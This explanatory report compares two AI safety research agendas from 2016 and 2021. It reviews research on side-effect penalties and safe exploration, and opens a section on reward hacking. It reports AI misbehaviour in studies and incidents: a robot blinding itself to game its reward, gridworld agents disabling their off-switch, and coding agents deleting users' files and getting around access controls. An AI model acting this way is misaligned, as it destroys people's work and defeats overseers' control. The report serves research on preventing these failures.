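# How academic AI safety research agendas changed between 2016 and 2021

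## The two papers and how their lists compare

AI safety research tries to keep artificial-intelligence systems from causing harm. Researchers in the field often publish agendas, which are lists of open problems they would like colleagues to work on. Two such agendas, published five years apart, addressed specialists in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which programs learn rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed twelve, in four groups, but had no heading for two of the original five. A 2024 agenda for language models, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, names both papers among the earlier compilations of the field's basic problems.

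The 2016 paper has six authors: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups; John Schulman of the AI laboratory OpenAI; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford University; and Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley. OpenAI's announcement of 21 June 2016, *Concrete AI safety problems*, credits the Google Brain researchers with leading the work. The 2021 paper has four authors: Dan Hendrycks and Steinhardt, by then both at UC Berkeley; Nicholas Carlini of Google; and Schulman, still at OpenAI. Because Schulman and Steinhardt worked on both lists, the differences are hard to attribute to a rival school of thought. Still, four of the original six, including both lead authors, had no part in the second list.

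Both groups wrote mainly for people who train models and run experiments. OpenAI said in its announcement of the 2016 paper that many machine-learning researchers wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents had focused on superintelligent machines, but Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation. They chose problems they considered ready for experiment and ended each of the five chapters with experiments to try, many in small simulated worlds. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a motivation for each of their problems, followed by research directions.

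### Some terms from machine learning

The designers of a machine-learning system choose an objective function, a formula that measures its performance as a number, and a training procedure adjusts the system to improve that number. In supervised learning, the number measures how well the system's answers match the labels people have given a set of examples, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system, or agent, takes actions in an environment such as a video game, receives a score called reward, and learns by trial and error which actions bring more of it, without being given the right answers.

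Most of the systems discussed in both papers are neural networks, which store the results of training in many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining is a long first stage of training on broad data, such as text from the internet, before developers choose a particular use. Developers can then adapt the model with a shorter round of training, or get what they want from it by wording a request well. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, is a pretrained language model.

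### The 2016 list

Amodei and colleagues wrote after a run of successes in computer vision, video games, self-driving cars and the board game Go. Three trends led them to expect more accidents. First, RL was becoming more promising, and an RL agent is much more entangled with its surroundings than a program that labels photographs. Second, agents and environments were growing more complex, which gives an agent more to damage and more ways to game its reward function. Third, systems were becoming more autonomous. A system that directly controls an industrial process can cause damage that people have no chance to correct, while the harm from a speech recogniser that only produces transcripts is limited. Amodei and colleagues discussed only RL agents and supervised learning, to keep the discussion concrete, but thought other kinds of system would probably raise similar issues. They mentioned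 language models in passing, as systems that might produce offensive text with high confidence.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI systems. In an accident, a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its example throughout.

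Two of the five problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective, which would cause harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. A negative side effect is harm to a part of the environment that the objective does not mention. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. If the robot earns reward for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none.

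The designer may instead know how to judge the behaviour, at least by asking a person, but find it impractical to do so often. The system then extrapolates from a few judgements, perhaps badly. This is the problem of scalable oversight, called "scalable supervision" in the same paper's abstract. For example, the robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside mobile phones. Asking the office workers whether they have lost anything would settle the doubtful cases, but the robot can't ask about every object on the floor.

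The other two problems arise when the objective is correct and would produce the right behaviour in a system with perfect beliefs. The system fails because it had too little training data, the data were poorly chosen, or the model was not expressive enough. Safe exploration is the problem of trying unfamiliar actions during learning without causing serious or irreversible harm. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, as when the robot applies cleaning habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

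### The 2021 list

Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues started from the size of ML systems, which were growing rapidly, acquiring new capabilities and moving into high-stakes settings such as hospitals, roads and military command centres. They still considered agents, because they expected future systems to be more agent-like. But they said that recent large-scale models had introduced new safety challenges. One of their examples was GPT-3, whose larger versions could do arithmetic that nobody had explicitly trained them to do.

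"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also defines the field more broadly, as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on long-tail risks, meaning rare events with severe consequences. Its case for starting early rests partly on older branches of engineering. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense according to which about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety occur early in its development. It also cites the internet, whose designers had neither safety nor security in mind, and where decades of patches have left the protection incomplete. The paper predicts that competition will push companies to take shortcuts, as it did at Boeing, whose 737 MAX airliner crashed twice in five months and killed 346 people.

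The paper has four areas. Robustness means withstanding rare events and attackers. Monitoring means detecting hazards, misuse and unexpected abilities in a model. Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Systemic safety means using ML to reduce dangers in the setting where people run the models. An appendix divides these areas into twelve problems and scores each from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability.

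| Area | Problem | Aim | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black Swans and Tail Risks | Endure rare, extreme events | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness | Adversarial Robustness | Withstand inputs that attackers craft to cause mistakes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly Detection | Flag unusual situations and new kinds of misuse | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitoring | Representative Outputs | Make a model's stated confidence and claims trustworthy | 3 | 2 | 2 |
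| Monitoring | Hidden Model Functionality | Find planted flaws and unforeseen abilities | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value Learning | Approximate human values that are hard to measure | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Translating Values to Action | Turn that knowledge into good choices | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Alignment | Proxy Gaming | Stop systems from exploiting an imperfect measure of success | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value Clarification | Correct objectives as ethical questions develop | 2 | 3 | 1 |
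| Alignment | Unintended Consequences | Avoid harm that nobody was aiming at | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic Safety | ML for Cybersecurity | Defend computer systems with ML | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic Safety | Informed Decision Making | Help institutions to forecast and weigh options | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Even the lowest score for importance, one point, means that progress on the problem would reduce the risk of catastrophes. Two points mean that it would directly reduce risks from potential permanent catastrophes, and three that it would do so for the more plausible ones. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had deliberately avoided basing their case on extreme outcomes, so the standard for importance had changed. For neglectedness, a topic gets one point if it is among the ten most researched at the leading conferences, and three if those conferences consistently publish few papers on it. For tractability, a problem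 gets one point if large efforts would probably produce little progress at present, and three if some progress would obviously be easy to make.

No problem has three points in every column. All three monitoring problems have the top score for importance, although monitoring was not a category in 2016. Unintended Consequences, the nearest successor to side effects, is among the most neglected and least tractable problems. Amodei and colleagues had already observed that side effects and reward hacking had received little study.

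Hendrycks and colleagues based these scores on their own judgement, not on counts of papers, and call them a rough sketch. A single score for a broad area can mislead. For example, they note that researchers have worked a great deal on adversarial robustness, but fairly little on robustness to kinds of attack that the defender did not foresee. They also warn that if everyone followed the table, the neglected problems would soon be crowded.

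Two further tables in the appendix match the twelve problems to kinds of risk and kinds of hazard. The risk categories come from a Department of Defense framework, with "personnel management" replaced by the reliability of individual ML systems. All twelve problems are marked as relevant to future risks, and each is also marked in at least one near-term category. Only Anomaly Detection is marked for all five hazards: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence, long tails, and adversaries and deception. The 2016 paper listed it among several existing research fields that might help with distributional shift.

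### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The four areas fit a way of breaking down risk that safety engineers use in other industries. Hendrycks and colleagues explain it in a footnote, as a hazard's prevalence multiplied by the amount of exposure to it and by the damage it does. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the tidier version:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

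A hazard is a source of danger. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to it, and vulnerability is their susceptibility to its damaging effects. The equation is notional, and the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact.

The footnote's example is a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor faster lowers the risk by changing the surroundings, as systemic safety does. Warning signs reduce exposure if people heed them and keep off, as monitoring does. Young adults face less risk than the elderly because a fall injures them less, and robustness similarly makes a system less vulnerable to harm. The example does not illustrate alignment, which aims to make the system itself less hazardous.

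Hendrycks and Mazeika state which factors each research area reduces. Robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, alignment reduces the hazards inherent in a model, and systemic safety can reduce all three. They also extend the equation by dividing the product of these factors by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. If people lost control of a strong AI system, that ability might be zero, and the risk would then have no limit.

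"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) classifies problems by where a design went wrong, so it has no natural place for a criminal who misuses a system that works as its designers intended. Under the 2021 paper's risk equation, such a person is another hazard, and work on any of the four areas might help.

### What the 2016 paper left to others

Amodei and colleagues knew how much they were leaving out. A chapter headed "Related Efforts" names six neighbouring subjects, all of which they considered urgent and promising:

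- privacy, when a system learns from sensitive data such as medical records
- fairness, or how to keep ML systems from discriminating
- security, meaning what a malicious adversary can do to an ML system
- abuse, meaning the use of ML systems to attack or harm people
- transparency, or how to understand what a complicated system is doing
- policy, meaning the prediction of economic and social consequences and the response to them

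A footnote distinguishes security from abuse. A criminal who fools a face-recognition system is attacking a legitimate ML system, which is a security problem, while one who trains a "smart hacker" program to break into a website is abusing ML.

The 2021 paper covers security and abuse. Adversarial Robustness is a security problem in the 2016 footnote's sense, and so is the half of Hidden Model Functionality that deals with backdoors, flaws that an attacker plants during training and triggers later. Abuse is covered under Anomaly Detection, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to use against malicious users as well as malfunctions, and under ML for Cybersecurity, where they worry about models that someone has trained further for hacking. The 2021 paper thus makes a research problem of the smart hacker, whom the 2016 paper mentioned only in a footnote.

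Transparency is only partly covered. The monitoring problems include making models' outputs honest and building tools to inspect models, but no heading is about understanding a network's inner workings in general. The wider field was already working on that. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classes 55.9% of the safety papers from 2020 as work on interpretability and understanding.

The 2021 paper also leaves out privacy, fairness and policy, and adds ethics to the exclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues say they strongly support research on all four but omit them for reasons of scope. The paper still touches on fairness, as one of the values a model might learn, and on policy, through Informed Decision Making, which would give political leaders forecasts. That would use ML to support policymaking, though, rather than study policy itself.

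### From five problems to twelve

In this report, a 2016 problem counts as dropped if it has no heading in the 2021 paper, even if its content survives under another heading. A problem counts as added if it first received its own heading in 2021, even if the 2016 paper touched on it.

| 2016 problem | 2021 problems that continue it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Unintended Consequences | Renamed and widened |
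| Reward hacking | Proxy Gaming | Renamed |
| Scalable oversight | None | Dropped; parts survive under Proxy Gaming |
| Safe exploration | None | Dropped; traces survive under Unintended Consequences |
| Distributional shift | Black Swans and Tail Risks; Anomaly Detection; Representative Outputs | Split |
| Not among the five | Adversarial Robustness; Hidden Model Functionality; Value Learning; Translating Values to Action; Value Clarification; ML for Cybersecurity; Informed Decision Making | Added |

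Hendrycks and colleagues do not match their problems to those in the earlier paper, so the matching is a matter of interpretation. They call their list a revised and expanded collection, say that it concentrates on problems that remain unsolved, and name robustness and parts of alignment as themes that extend the earlier paper. At the end of the appendix, they say that the field has discarded some previously proposed problems, but they do not say which.

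Some of the pairings are only partial. Representative Outputs, which is paired with distributional shift, covers calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Amodei and colleagues had discussed calibration for speech recognisers on unfamiliar recordings. Representative Outputs also covers honesty, which they had not treated as a separate problem. The main text of the 2021 paper separates calibration from honesty, and backdoors from emergent capabilities, so it has fourteen motivations where the appendix has twelve problems. Scalable oversight and safe exploration, the two problems dropped from the 2016 list, are not headings in the main text either.

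Parts of the earlier problems survive in the 2021 paper. Under Proxy Gaming, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest systems that verify statements people would struggle to check in a reasonable time, which is recognisably a question of oversight. Under Unintended Consequences, they ask for agents that act cautiously and prefer actions that are easy to reverse.

Amodei and colleagues also touched on some problems without giving them headings. They had no heading for adversarial robustness, but they warned that an agent might exploit errors in a learned reward function much as an attacker exploits errors in an image classifier. They had no heading for value learning, but one remedy they suggested for side effects was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent and a person work together to achieve the person's goals. The rule about headings therefore measures how prominent authors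 made a problem, and is a poor guide to when someone first thought of it.

### Versions of the 2021 paper

The 2021 list also changed after publication. Hendrycks and colleagues revised the paper several times up to June 2022, and the names and scores above follow the latest version. The fourth area was called "External Safety" when the paper was released in September 2021, and it still had that name in the third version, from December 2021. It had become "Systemic Safety" by April 2022, though the latest version still mentions "external safety risks" in its discussion of earlier agendas.

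The description of alignment also changed. At release, the authors summarized alignment as steering ML systems, but the latest abstract describes it as "reducing inherent model hazards". Both revisions bring the wording closer to the risk equation, for which Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish a system's inherent hazards from the systemic hazards around it. The new name probably came from that vocabulary.

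## Side effects and safe exploration

Two of the five problems from 2016 concern damage that an agent does to its surroundings. They are easy to confuse because a broken vase could be an example of either, depending on why it broke.

A negative side effect comes from the reward function. If the designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room and does not mention the vase in its way, the robot loses no reward by breaking the vase. More training won't help, because a robot that has found the best possible route will still go through the vase if that saves time. An exploration accident comes from the learning process. The reward function may include a large penalty for broken vases, but the robot has not yet learned what happens when it drives into one and finds out by trying.

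In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe safe exploration as a learning problem and side effects as a reward design problem. Methods for one only partly address the other. For example, an agent that explores very cautiously to avoid ever losing reward still has no reason to avoid breaking a vase that its reward function leaves out.

A designer can penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but nobody can list everything else that could go wrong, such as the robot shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. Amodei and colleagues thought a general solution was worth seeking because very different tasks have similar side effects, and knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, since the present state of a room tends to reflect what people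 want.

### Penalising impact

The first remedy they discussed was an impact penalty, which makes it costly for the agent to change its environment. The agent then maximises

reward − λ × distance(current state, baseline state)

The baseline state is whatever the designer compares the world with, and λ sets how heavily change counts against the agent.

Suppose the short path across the room is worth 1.0 but breaks the vase, while a detour is worth 0.9 and leaves everything as it was. If the penalty is λ per unit of distance and a broken vase counts as a distance of 1, the short path is worth 1.0 − λ and the detour is still worth 0.9. The agent takes the detour only if λ is greater than 0.1.

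A very large λ would be a mistake, because some tasks require irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If the omelette is worth 1.0 and the broken eggs count as a distance of 1, the agent cooks only if λ is below 1. Any value between 0.1 and 1 therefore gives the right behaviour for both the vase and the omelette. A strict rule against irreversible actions would save the vase but forbid the omelette, whatever the omelette was worth.

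Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. The best-known measure of influence is empowerment, which is how much information an agent's possible actions can carry about the future state of the world. It measures precision of control more than size of effect, so the ability to press a button that cuts power to a million houses counts as only one bit. An agent could also lower its empowerment by smashing the vase now, which removes the option of smashing it later.

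### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline for measuring side effects is the starting state. Amodei and colleagues saw that an agent using this baseline would resist every change, including natural changes and those that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, and either of the two distance measures that performed best overall, the agent took the dish off the belt before it reached the customer.

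A better candidate is the inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates another bad incentive, called offsetting. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. So the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

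*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a stepwise version of the baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, the simplest form of this baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. To catch such cases, the method has to simulate several steps ahead, both with and without the action.

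Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that the stepwise method can still fail. In their example, an agent opens the door of a house to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for the predicted damage when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then shuts the door, so it leaves the door open. They therefore recommended comparing with inaction from the start, even though that baseline had led to offsetting in their 2018 tests and the stepwise one had not. Shutting the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo the agent's own effects, but people would want only the first, and comparing with a baseline does not by itself distinguish them.

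Doing nothing is also hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not passive in any useful sense, and a car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that an agent with the stepwise baseline might decide that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel. The designer could use "keep following the road" as the baseline, but that works only for driving, and the aim was a method that does not depend on the task. Krakovna and colleagues left the choice of baseline outside the scope of their 2020 paper.

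### Relative reachability

The designer must also choose how to measure distance from the baseline state. One option is the difficulty of returning to that state. Any irreversible action raises this measure to its maximum, so an agent that has to break one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a gridworld in which a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the side. Neither choice allows an exact return to the starting position, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box. The simple measure penalizes both choices equally, so the agent took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner.

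Relative reachability counts how many possibilities the agent has closed off. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with every step the journey takes, and is 0 if the journey is impossible. The distance is then

average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Once a box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, so this measure penalizes a box in the corner more than a box at the side. With this measure, the agent pushed the box to the side under all three baselines. When Krakovna and colleagues combined it with the stepwise baseline, the agent also left the sushi alone and kept the rescued vase off the belt.

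The method is hard to use in practice because it computes the reachability of every state from every other, which means a million pairs in a world with a thousand states. It also needs a simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues said the exact version was not tractable in anything more complex than a gridworld.

### Attainable utility preservation

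Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which considers the goals an agent can still pursue rather than the states it can still reach. Broken factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows what that is.

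The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, the agent learns Q(s, a), the most reward it could still collect if it took action a in state s and acted as well as possible afterwards. The penalty adds up the changes:

penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The agent's reward is the ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty, after a rescaling that makes λ comparable across situations.

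Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. In the gridworld with the box, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. This suggests that an agent's prospects of achieving different goals tend to be correlated. If they were largely unrelated, the designers would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects someone to switch it off could disable the switch, which would make it better able to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent using the inaction baseline disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it covered all change. Penalising gains also reduces the agent's incentive to make useful changes.

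In these tests, the version of AUP that learned without a simulator failed the off-switch task because disabling the switch has a delayed effect. The agent also never completes its task when the penalty weight λ is above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode and prevents the agent from pursuing the auxiliary goals, so the rescaled penalty for finishing is exactly 1. The agent therefore receives 1 − λ for finishing, which is negative when λ is above 1.

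### SafeLife

The gridworlds each had a few dozen states and one planned accident. Wainwright and Eckersley, of the non-profit Partnership on AI, built SafeLife as a harder test. It uses the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living square dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. Under these rules, a small disturbance can grow into a large one. An agent moves through the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red ones. There are often fragile green patterns nearby, and damaging them does not affect the agent's score.

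The side-effect score compares the green patterns at the end with those that would have developed without the agent. Some levels contain squares that create new life at random, which makes a single comparison unreliable. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore sample 1,000 states from each history and measure how far the living squares would have to move to turn one average arrangement into the other. They insist that the score not be used in training, because teaching an agent to spare green squares would be trivial and would not show that it avoids side effects in general. Agents trained with a standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), scored well on their tasks but caused large side effects. A simple penalty for change produced safe behaviour only in limited cases.

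Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife, which has billions of states. They used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the reward to preserve. The table compares the results with those of a PPO agent trained without a penalty.

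| SafeLife task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green squares | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green squares | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 39% | 111% |

The first and last rows show that agents still some way from perfect play can cause fewer side effects without getting worse at their main task, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that this trade-off was unavoidable. These results are also the best evidence that an impact penalty can work outside a toy world. But between a quarter and three quarters of the damage remained, and Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, usually sets of eight. In a further experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels.

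A cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, prevented more damage than AUP on two of the three tasks without random growth, but the agent earned less reward. On tasks with random growth, the agent with the cruder penalty moved erratically and usually earned nothing, as expected when an agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause. The AUP agent could fail too, and stopped moving altogether when Turner and colleagues raised the penalty weight λ far enough.

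### Future tasks

By 2020 the methods worked in some cases, but their justification wasn't rigorous. Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a penalty from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, such as put flowers in a vase it has already broken.

Their method gives the agent a bonus for keeping future tasks possible. At the end of the current task, the bonus is

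β × sum over future tasks i of F(i) × V(i)

F(i) is the probability of task i. V(i) is 1 if the agent has already achieved that task, and it decreases with the number of steps the task would still take. The constant β sets how much the future counts. In the experiments, every state of the world was an equally likely future goal.

On its own, this bonus again gives the agent an incentive to steal the sushi, because some future tasks involve the dish. Krakovna and colleagues therefore gave credit for a future task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. They proved that, in worlds without randomness, this removes the incentive to interfere and produces the same incentives as relative reachability. The gain was therefore mainly a better justification for the penalty.

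The tests used the sushi, vase and box worlds and a puzzle where the agent may trap boxes against walls while collecting coins. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode, counting interference in the sushi world and side effects in the other three environments.

| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
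| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly in the cases it could run, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. The approximation, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of future tasks, could run with three boxes and prevented about two thirds of the side effects there.

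### Learning under a cost limit

None of these methods protects the environment while the agent is learning. Turner and colleagues state that an agent using AUP can make serious mistakes during training.

Safe exploration had a much longer research history than side effects, and Amodei and colleagues thought it was arguably the most studied of their five problems. An agent has to try actions that don't look best to discover better ones. Common methods pick some actions at random or assume that anything unfamiliar is promising, and neither approach accounts for danger. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which experiment is safer. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

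Engineers can write a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This is feasible when few things can go wrong and the engineers know them all, but not for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues discussed learning in simulation or from expert demonstrations, and restricting experiments to safe conditions. A quadcopter, for instance, could experiment high above the ground, where there is time to rescue it. The researchers also wanted a set of test environments with many different kinds of danger.

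Amodei helped to build one. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected that the limits of simulation, especially of simulated people, would push developers to train RL agents directly in the real world. A robot there should never injure anyone while it explores. They proposed constrained RL as the standard way to state the problem. The agent receives a cost as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit:

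maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ limit

With an ordinary penalty, the designer has to guess the right weight, λ. If λ is too low, the agent is reckless, and if it is too high, the agent may do nothing. With a limit, say five collisions per run, a training method can adjust λ automatically, raising it when collisions exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. Packt Hub, a technology news site, quoted OpenAI's summary of the advantage: "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs".

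The benchmark, Safety Gym, has 18 environments in which simulated robots must complete a task without, for example, running into clutter. The researchers tested PPO and a similar method, versions of both with an adjustable penalty, and constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm made for constraints. Neurohive reported that these methods easily solved the simplest environments but could not solve the hardest.

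Constrained RL does not solve the problem of side effects, because the cost signal covers only the harms that the designer thought of. It is also meant to keep agents safe while they learn. In OpenAI's 2019 post announcing the *Safety Gym* benchmark, the ideal is a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Constrained RL falls short of this ideal if the agent starts with no knowledge and learns about costs only by incurring them, because it must then have some accidents first.

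### What survived in 2021

The 2021 paper renamed side effects "Unintended Consequences" and broadened the definition to cover outcomes that neither an agent nor the people who set its objective intended. The main ML example from Hendrycks and colleagues is a platform that maximised clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment and got many of its users addicted, which is very different from the earlier example of a broken vase. The research they suggest is much closer to the earlier work. They cite SafeLife, AUP in SafeLife and the future-task method, and call for agents that avoid disrupting things whose value is unclear.

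Safe exploration almost disappeared. The only remnant is a suggestion that ML systems learn to abide by constraints, with citations to the Safety Gym paper and a study in which people blocked an agent's dangerous actions.

The results show that researchers had not solved these problems. The best SafeLife agents still did considerable damage, and no method tested succeeded in the hardest Safety Gym environments. Hendrycks and colleagues also considered side effects unsolved, giving Unintended Consequences the top score for neglectedness and the lowest for tractability.

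Research may have been stuck. The lowest tractability score can mean either that there is a conceptual bottleneck or that progress requires far more advanced ML, and the search for a baseline looks like a conceptual bottleneck. Each new proposal between 2016 and 2020 fixed the previous one's bad incentive but left or created another, and by 2020 researchers were recommending a baseline they had earlier found inadequate.

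The methods were also tied to small simulated worlds. They assume that one available action amounts to doing nothing, and most need either a simulator or a long period of random exploration. This seems to better explain why safe exploration became less urgent, although work on it continued. *GUARD* (2023), for example, is a benchmark that builds on Safety Gym. The case for urgency in 2019 rested on agents that would learn by trial and error in the real world with little prior knowledge, whereas a large pretrained model has already learned about dangers from text. For side effects, I would put more weight on the unsolved problem of choosing a baseline, since knowing what a vase is does not settle which changes should count against the agent.

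### Software agents that delete files

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues gave an example involving software rather than robots: an agent that removes a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily. By 2026 people were reporting many accidents of this kind, caused by language models that can run commands on a computer, often to write software.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits. Agents overwrote files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. Some wiped entire drives or home directories. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, including 23% with total loss of the data.

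*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on users' issue reports and earlier research papers. It counts 134 issue reports of destructive operations, such as deleting code or data without permission, and another 100 of agents getting around access controls. It found no examples of either in the papers. In one case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, replaced them with code that did not work, and destroyed 23 days of work. Neither study's figures give a rate of accidents, because people seldom file a report when an agent behaves well, but they do show that the damage is real and often permanent.

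Researchers can also provoke such behaviour without any malicious request. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), vague instructions to tidy up led agents that operate a computer to treat source files and backups as clutter. Requests to copy or synchronise folders sometimes led them to wipe the destination first. *AgentAuditor* (2025), a benchmark for judging whether an agent behaved safely, has 165 cases in which an agent changed a system without checking that this was safe. In one, the agent reformats a hard drive on request without looking for critical files. In another 210 cases, the agent acts without confirmation or consent, for example by buying a non-refundable flight.

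These accidents happened while trained systems were in use, so they are side effects rather than exploration accidents. But not all of them fit the 2016 explanation, in which an agent causes harm because its objective gives that harm no weight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a command will do to files. A penalty for deleting files would not deter an agent that does not foresee the deletion.

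Developers have mostly turned to restrictions on what an agent can do. *Agentao* (2026), for example, describes software that stands between a language model and the computer and decides whether each action is authorised. It treats the model as an unreliable component that may misunderstand its instructions, and it makes risky actions explicit and records them. This is closer to the hard-coded rule for the robot helicopter than to an impact penalty, and it has the same weakness, since someone must decide in advance what to forbid. Some research still uses impact penalties. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the AUP penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker overseers. They report that it restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on coding tasks and reduced ethical violations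 in text games.

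## Reward hacking, proxy gaming and human values

Reward hacking occurs when an agent games what its reward function includes, whereas side effects come from what the function leaves out. Amodei and colleagues gave an example from outside machine learning, in which an evolutionary search for a circuit that could keep time instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. They also expected reward hacking to persist once it began, because an agent with an easy source of reward has no reason to give it up.

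Amodei and colleagues thought the designers' mistakes in these cases had general causes that researchers could study, and they listed six.

| Source | How it leads to reward hacking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The designer can reward only what imperfect sensors show | A cleaning robot closes its eyes and sees no mess |
| Complicated systems | More code and more possible strategies mean more bugs to exploit | An agent could in principle run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario |
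| Abstract rewards | A neural network has to learn a concept such as "done well", and gives some inputs absurdly high values | An agent produces an input that fools the network |
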